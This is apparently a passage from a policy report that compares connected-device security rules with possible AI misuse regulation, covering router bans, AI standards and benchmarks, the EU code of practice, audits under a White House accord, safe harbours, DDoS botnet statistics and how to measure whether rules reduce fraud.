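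Unlike a fine, the ban applies before a sale and needs no proof of a fault. But it depends on where a router comes from instead of how secure it is, so a foreign router with excellent security needs an exemption that an American router with a shared password doesn't. Origin was not the obvious problem in the Volt Typhoon campaign either. The US Department of Justice said in 2024 that most of the hijacked routers were Cisco and Netgear models, both American brands, and were vulnerable because they were so old that their makers no longer supported them.

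The ban also does not apply to existing models, which households can keep using and shops can keep selling. Under the FCC's rules, a ban like this would normally block even routine changes to those models, so the agency issued a waiver that allows software updates until 1 March 2027. As of spring 2026, the agency had not decided what would happen after that.

If the waiver ended on that date with nothing to replace it, a router bought on 1 February 2027 would get four weeks of security updates, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act will normally require five years. A rule meant to keep attackers out would leave millions of working routers exposed to every flaw found later, and the resulting botnets would also harm people who had never owned one of the routers.

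A similar ban on foreign AI models would be even harder to justify as protection for third parties. A router has to pass through customs, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Honest companies that obeyed the ban would lose access to safer versions, while fraudsters would keep the old version they had already downloaded.

### No standard for a model that resists misuse

A developer could easily write a statement of compliance like Versuni's, but would have little to declare in it, because existing AI standards mostly don't cover misuse. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, so a certificate shows that the company has procedures for handling risks, not that its model will refuse to help a fraudster. In 2025 ETSI, the body behind the device standard, published security requirements for AI systems, but these mainly protect the systems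 from attackers rather than protecting third parties from harm the systems could cause.

Benchmarks come closer to testing misuse. MLCommons, an industry group, released one called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of requests in 12 hazard categories and grades the chatbot on how often its answers are unacceptable. The grades make models easier to compare, but the first version used only single requests, so it didn't test what happens when a criminal rewords a request 60 times. The benchmark also doesn't measure how quickly a provider closes a fraudulent account.

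California has adopted a version of self-declaration that does not need a common standard. Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The state can therefore punish a developer for breaking its promises, much as the FTC did with TRENDnet. But under either approach, a company can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less.

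A standard for misuse would be more useful if it covered the provider's conduct as well as the model's answers. It could require a provider to cancel a stolen access key within an hour of a report, to review an account within two days of its monitoring system flagging it, and to test each new version against jailbreaks the provider already knows about. An inspector can confirm whether a provider has done these things. Meeting the requirements would not prove that a model is safe from misuse, just as meeting the UK's three requirements does not prove that a camera is secure.

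Labels are less promising, because a public rating that could help a company choose the model with the best safeguards for a children's chatbot would also help a romance scammer find the one with the worst. A regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum standard of safeguards for every hosted model, as Singapore does for routers, and publishing only whether a model meets it.

Outside testing before release is feasible for the most capable models, since US government researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026 before the suspended models returned to service. But a provider can change a hosted model at any time, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. An outside body would have to retest after major changes and monitor the provider between tests.

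An AI regulator would have a large advantage over OPSS, whose product rules apply to about 307,000 businesses, because only a small number of companies train the most capable models. It could examine all of them each year instead of relying on samples, but it would still struggle to oversee the many thousands of people who alter open-weight models.

### The EU's code of practice and the AI Office

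The EU has come closest to an official yardstick. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable ones. A developer that signs agrees to assess its model's risks, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, test the model and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It should normally use independent outside evaluators too.

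Developers must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can point to the code to show that they comply, and those that don't must show it in some other way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of conformity like the one for radio equipment. Developers also set much of the test they are held to, because they propose the level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

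The AI Office can therefore question whether a developer's promise is good enough, which OPSS cannot do with a manufacturer's statement. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. SB 53's $1 million penalty would be 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it will use them more readily than OPSS has used its own.

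The code would protect only some of the third parties described so far. It requires developers to consider four large-scale risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The data thefts by the suspected ShinyHunters criminals fit the cyberattack category. The dating-app fraud probably fits none of the four, because it was ordinary deception on a large scale and did not depend on a dangerous new ability.

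The safety chapter also applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴, so it would not be covered unless the Commission designated it for other reasons, even though it would be almost as useful to a romance scammer as a model just over the threshold.

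### What the White House accord's auditors would check

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and originally had no deadlines.

AI companies agreed to some compliance checks in early December 2026. By 31 December, each has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a committee of independent board members meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to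 'monitor model safety'*.

Auditors will be limited in what they can do at first, because the deadline for hiring one falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Each company will also write its own standards, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the company did not write. Under the accord, an auditor could find that a developer followed its internal standards perfectly without determining whether those standards were any good. Results from six auditors using six sets of standards would also be impossible to compare.

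Even so, an auditor with access to a provider's records could check things that outsiders cannot. Suppose a provider's monitoring flagged 10,000 accounts for possible fraud last year, and its policy is to review each within two days. The auditor picks 200 at random and finds that 12 waited longer. The provider missed its target in 6% of the sample, and the rate for all 10,000 is probably between 3% and 10%. A regulator could use that figure, and so could someone defrauded through an account that was reviewed late.

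The sample would not include accounts that the monitoring never flagged, such as those of a studio like the one behind the dating apps. To check for such misses, the auditor could set up test accounts that imitate known frauds and count how many the provider catches. The companies would have to agree to this in advance, or the auditor's accounts would look like real crime.

Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. The D-Link settlement dealt with this better by giving the government the right to approve the auditor. A government that wanted stronger audits could ask for the same right, and require the auditor to report serious findings to a public authority as well as to the company's board.

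Nobody can fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary accord. If a company falsely told the public that an auditor had checked its models, the FTC might be able to punish it for deception, but not for skipping the audit. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

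### A safe harbour for developers who meet a standard

Governments can reward compliance as well as punish breaches. The safe harbour discussed earlier protects outside researchers, but lawmakers could also give developers who meet a recognised standard protection from lawsuits. Ohio did something similar for data breaches in 2018, giving businesses a defence against some claims if their security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. Similarly, a manufacturer can satisfy California's device law through an approved labelling scheme.

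The case for a safe harbour is strongest where lawsuits discourage safety testing, the problem that Ramakrishnan raised. Developers have a reason to run safety tests if the standard requires them and meeting it brings protection. A clear standard also helps small developers, who cannot afford years in court to find out what "reasonable care" means.

A safe harbour could discourage developers from doing more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer meets a standard written last year and then learns of a new kind of attack. An extra safeguard would cost it $200,000 and prevent $600,000 of harm to outsiders. Without a safe harbour, the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay for that harm if it does nothing. That is an expected cost of $300,000, so it adds the safeguard. With complete protection from lawsuits, it saves $200,000 by doing nothing, and outsiders lose $600,000.

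Weaker protection would avoid much of this. Courts could presume that a developer that met the standard had taken reasonable care, but let a victim rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a specific danger and ignored it. In the example, the developer knew about the new attack, so it would still have a reason to act. A certificate would not shield the provider that confirmed a fraud on 3 March and left the account open until 20 March.

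The EU's Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers less protection. Breaking a mandatory safety rule counts against a manufacturer, but complying with the rule does not generally shield it from liability. Manufacturers therefore remain under pressure to do more than the minimum, but they have less certainty about their liability.

Any safe harbour also needs an adequate standard and someone independent to check compliance. A manufacturer could reasonably claim protection for using random, unique passwords, because an expert can confirm that it does. No comparable test exists for safeguards against misuse, and if developers wrote the standard, a safe harbour would let them decide when their victims could sue. Lawmakers could start with narrow protections for duties that an auditor can verify, such as cancelling stolen keys on time. A provider that met this duty would have a defence against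 claims that it cancelled a key too slowly, but not against claims about its model's other safeguards.

For open-weight models, the protection would have to depend on tests done before publication, judged by what experts knew at the time. Withdrawing that protection because somebody invented a new attack two years later would be unfair, since the developer could no longer change the copies people had already downloaded. But a developer that learned criminals were using its model to break into hospitals, and kept offering the same download, should lose protection for the copies it gave out after that.

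## Measuring whether harm to third parties fell

A regulator that checks compliance learns whether companies follow a rule, but not whether the rule protects anyone. Compliance, device safety and harm to third parties are separate measures, and people often confuse them. Compliance is how many manufacturers do what the law requires. Device safety is how hard it is for a stranger to hijack the devices in people's homes. Harm to third parties is the damage attacks do to people and organisations that never bought or used those devices.

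One measure can improve without the others improving. A manufacturer can publish a disclosure policy and ignore the reports it receives, which raises compliance but leaves its cameras as weak as before. Cameras can also become more secure while attackers switch to TV boxes, in which case harm to third parties may not fall.

The evidence on compliance with connected-device rules is fairly good. The share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2025. The evidence on safety is weaker, since the best figure for default passwords predates the bans. No public source totals third parties' losses, so the closest substitute is the number and size of denial-of-service attacks.

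### Attack numbers since the bans

Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web, blocked 47.1 million denial-of-service attacks in 2025, according to ITdaily's *Cloudflare records 31.4 Tbps attack record in quarterly report*. That was 121% more than in 2024, according to Arabian Reseller's *Cloudflare Reports Record 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack in Q4 2025* (2026). The largest attack reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the attack that hit Brian Krebs's website in 2016, but it lasted only 35 seconds.

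Most of the growth came from network-layer attacks, which overwhelm a connection or a machine with raw traffic instead of requests for web pages. Cloudflare blocked 11.4 million of these in 2024, 34.4 million in 2025, and 41.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The table combines figures from Cloudflare (2026) with the quarterly counts in The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

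| Quarter of 2026 | Network-layer attacks blocked | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April to June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July to September | 18.2 million | 251 |

Cloudflare's 2026 reports give the number of web-page requests it blocked rather than the number of attacks, so there is no 2026 attack total to compare with the 47.1 million.

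Other companies that sell DDoS protection recorded different trends. NETSCOUT's *How Botnet-Driven DDoS Attacks Evolved in 2H 2025* reports more than 8 million attacks in the second half of 2025, about the same as in the first half. Gibson's *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that NETSCOUT counted 9.1 million in the first half of 2026. Link11's *European Cyber Report 2026 Mid Year* (2026) found 42% fewer attacks on its network in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the traffic in those attacks grew by 61%. All three companies saw very large attacks become more frequent or larger in that half-year.

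These counts give no reason to think the device rules have reduced attacks. They do not show that the rules failed either, because attacks might have grown even faster without them.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the March 2026 disruption

Two botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, were behind many of the largest attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as separate malware run by the same operators. Aisuru took over routers, cameras, video recorders and firewalls. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) put its size at about 500,000 machines, while *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated 1 to 4 million. Kimwolf spread mainly through unofficial Android TV streaming boxes, and Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates that it infected more than 2 million devices.

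On 19 March 2026, authorities in the US, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices and issued more than 316,000 attack commands, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

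The authorities seized domains and servers that the operators used to control the botnets, which does not make the devices safer. Cloudflare suggests that the operation may explain the fall in attacks above 1 terabit per second between July and September. But such attacks had risen sixfold in the quarter after the operation, so the link is uncertain. In another operation, authorities in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of attack-for-hire services, and Cloudflare thinks this may explain why attack traffic declined after April. Crediting device rules with either fall would require ruling out the effect of the police work.

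New botnets have appeared since March. Cloudflare classified 46.5% of the network-layer traffic it blocked from July to September as Mirai, whose source code has been public for ten years.

### Why a password ban could not stop Kimwolf

Kimwolf's operators could control many of the TV boxes without guessing a password, because the boxes came with a maintenance feature switched on that accepted commands from anyone who could reach it. The UK ban does not apply to a device without a password, so it does not address this weakness.

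A home router normally stops strangers on the internet from reaching such a feature. Kimwolf's operators got past the router by misusing residential proxy services, which route their customers' traffic through household internet connections. Several of these services also let customers reach devices inside the home. Synthient analysed exposed Android devices on one large proxy network and found that 67% required no login.

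Some TV boxes came with unwanted software already installed. Synthient purchased several of the most commonly infected models and found malicious proxy software running on them. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a large group of TV boxes that ship with similar software and no discernible security. A password ban works on manufacturers that are careless or want to save money, but it does little about a supplier that profits from leaving the device insecure.

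Many sellers of these boxes are also hard for regulators to reach. Synthient found large numbers of infected devices in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, where the UK and Californian bans do not apply. Duties on importers and shops could keep some boxes out of Britain or the EU, but sellers can still ship those boxes to other countries, where attackers can use them against British or European victims.

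The quickest fix came from a proxy service rather than the boxes' manufacturer. Synthient warned 11 proxy services on 17 December 2025, and by 28 December the one that appeared to be Kimwolf's main route had blocked access to devices on households' local networks. That service was better placed to address this weakness than millions of owners or a manufacturer that was unwilling to act.

National rules could reach the Aisuru botnet more easily, because it infected well-known brands of router and drew most of its attack power in October 2025 from devices on US networks. But its operators infected devices in several ways, allegedly including tampering with a manufacturer's software before it reached customers, and a ban on default passwords would have blocked only some of these methods.

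### What the attack counts cannot show

Any early verdict is unreliable because many devices still in use were bought before the rules took effect. At the end of 2025, the UK ban had been in force for 20 months. If devices last eight years and people replace them at a steady rate, about 21% (20/96) of those in British homes had been bought since the ban began. Suppose Britain has 2% of the world's connected devices. Even if every manufacturer complied, the ban would have covered about 0.4% of the devices an attacker could recruit, which is too few to notice in a worldwide count.

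The effect could be much larger if manufacturers made the same change everywhere, but then every country would get the safer devices and none would be left for comparison.

National rankings can also mislead. After its password ban had taken effect, the UK rose 36 places in the last quarter of 2025 to become the sixth most attacked place in Cloudflare's data. This doesn't show whether the ban worked, because the ranking is based on where the targets are. The ban changes devices in Britain, but the people those devices would have attacked may live anywhere.

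One company's count also depends on who its customers are. If Cloudflare gains customers, or its customers become more attractive targets, it will block more attacks even if the worldwide total stays the same. Cloudflare reports attacks that it stopped, many of which may have harmed nobody, while a small attack on an unprotected business can close its website for a day. The count also leaves out other harm, such as the disruption that Yoachimik and Pacheco note Aisuru's traffic caused to US internet providers it wasn't targeting.

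The choice of months to compare can reverse the result. Cloudflare's published figures imply that it blocked at least 14 million network-layer attacks in the first quarter of 2025 and 10.0 million in the first quarter of 2026. Between the third quarters of the same years, its count rose from 5.9 million to 18.2 million. If a law had taken effect on 1 January 2026, its supporters could have used the first quarters to claim that attacks fell by more than 25%, while its opponents could have used the third quarters to claim that they tripled.

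A better test of the device rules would record the model and sale date of each infected device, then compare infection rates for devices sold before and after a ban. Researchers have already traced infected devices to their manufacturers, so part of this is feasible. The comparison would show whether newer devices are safer, but measuring whether third parties lose less would still require data from victims.

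### A baseline and incident data for an AI rule

When they regulate AI, lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by planning the evaluation before a rule takes effect. Suppose a law requires providers of hosted models to review an account within two days after their monitoring flags it for fraud. The evaluation would measure compliance as the share of flagged accounts that providers review on time. It would measure safety as how often providers stop a fraud, which an auditor can estimate with test accounts that imitate known frauds. It would measure harm as the number of people defrauded with the help of AI and the amount of money they lose.

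The baseline should cover at least two years of monthly figures and end before the government announces the rule, since providers may act before it takes effect. One year is too short to separate a trend from an unusual few months. The trend matters because AI use is growing quickly and fraud may grow with it, so a successful rule might only slow the increase.

Figures on harm should not come from providers alone. A rule that makes providers look harder for fraud will lead them to find more of it, so their counts could rise because the rule is working. Bank records, police reports and a regular household survey would give a steadier measure of how many people lose money and how much they lose.

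Victims rarely know whether a criminal used AI. Investigators could therefore take a random sample of fraud cases each quarter and ask providers to search their records for the messages that the victims received. For each case they would record:

- the date, the type of fraud, the victim's country and the loss
- which model the criminal used, if anyone can tell, and whether it was hosted or open-weight
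- whether the provider had flagged the account before the victim paid, and when it acted

The sample has to be fairly large. With 500 cases a quarter, a fall from 20% to 15% in the share traced to regulated providers would be barely distinguishable from chance variation. Investigators could not trace most cases involving open-weight models, because no provider holds a record of the conversation, so a case that matches no provider's records may involve an open-weight model, a foreign provider or no AI at all.

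### How compliance can rise while harm stays the same

The next table gives invented results for the two-day rule. It assumes that each fraud operation deceives 50 people.

| Measure | Year before the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts reviewed within two days | 40% | 95% |
| Auditor's imitation frauds that providers stopped | 30% | 60% |
| Fraud operations using regulated models | 800 | 400 |
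| Fraud operations using other models | 200 | 600 |
| People defrauded | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A regulator could truthfully report that compliance had more than doubled, safeguards had improved and fraud on regulated models had halved, even if just as many people were losing money as before.

At least two explanations fit these totals. All 400 operations that left the regulated models may have moved to unregulated ones, in which case the rule protected nobody. Or 300 may have moved and 100 stopped, while 100 new groups started using unregulated models and would have done so anyway. In that case the rule prevented 100 operations and spared 5,000 people. To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

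### Staggered start dates and displacement

If every provider starts on the same day, the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of a police operation or a new model released in the same month. Lawmakers could stagger the start dates, for example by drawing lots to decide which providers begin in January and which in July. Other events should affect both groups, so a difference between them is better evidence of the rule's effect. With only a few large providers, the groups might differ by chance. A provider could instead assign individual accounts by lot, as researchers did with infected households in the quarantine trial.

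Displacement, the movement of criminals from regulated models to others, can make this comparison badly wrong. Suppose each group's models are used in 1,000 frauds in the six months before January. In the next six months, the figure falls to 800 for the providers that have started and rises to 1,300 for those still waiting. The usual calculation assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount:

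(800 − 1,000) − (1,300 − 1,000) = −500

The rule therefore appears to have prevented 500 frauds. But suppose that without it, each group would have risen to 1,100. The rule reduced frauds at the regulated providers by 300, but criminals carried out 200 of those with the other providers' models instead. The total is 2,100 instead of 2,200, so the rule prevented only 100 frauds. The comparison exaggerates the benefit fivefold because it counts each fraud that moved twice, as a decrease in the regulated group and an increase in the other.

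Introducing the rule in stages, for example to a fifth of providers, then half, then all, would help show whether criminals switch providers to avoid it. If fraud at the providers not yet covered jumps each time others join, criminals are probably moving. Investigators could also check whether the payment accounts, phone numbers or scripts from a closed operation reappear in later cases involving another model. Once the rule covers all providers, any further movement would be to models outside it, and would probably show up as a growing share of cases that match no provider's records.

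The attack statistics show how quickly criminals can switch methods. In one technique, attackers make a type of company directory server send large amounts of data to the victim. Cloudflare reports that attacks using this technique fell by 99.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while attacks using a similar technique with domain-name servers grew by 215%. Network-layer attacks as a whole rose by 38%, so a count of the first technique alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was almost solved.

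Criminals can also switch to models that a rule on mainstream providers would not reach. According to NETSCOUT, attack-for-hire services already use language models from the dark web to help unskilled customers launch attacks. An evaluation that covered only mainstream providers would miss the people who moved to those models.

An evaluation of rules for open-weight models would take longer, because people can keep using versions they downloaded before the rules took effect. Investigators would need to record each model's name and, where possible, its version, and follow cases for several years. If criminals keep using old versions, harm may not fall for some time, even if every new release is safer.
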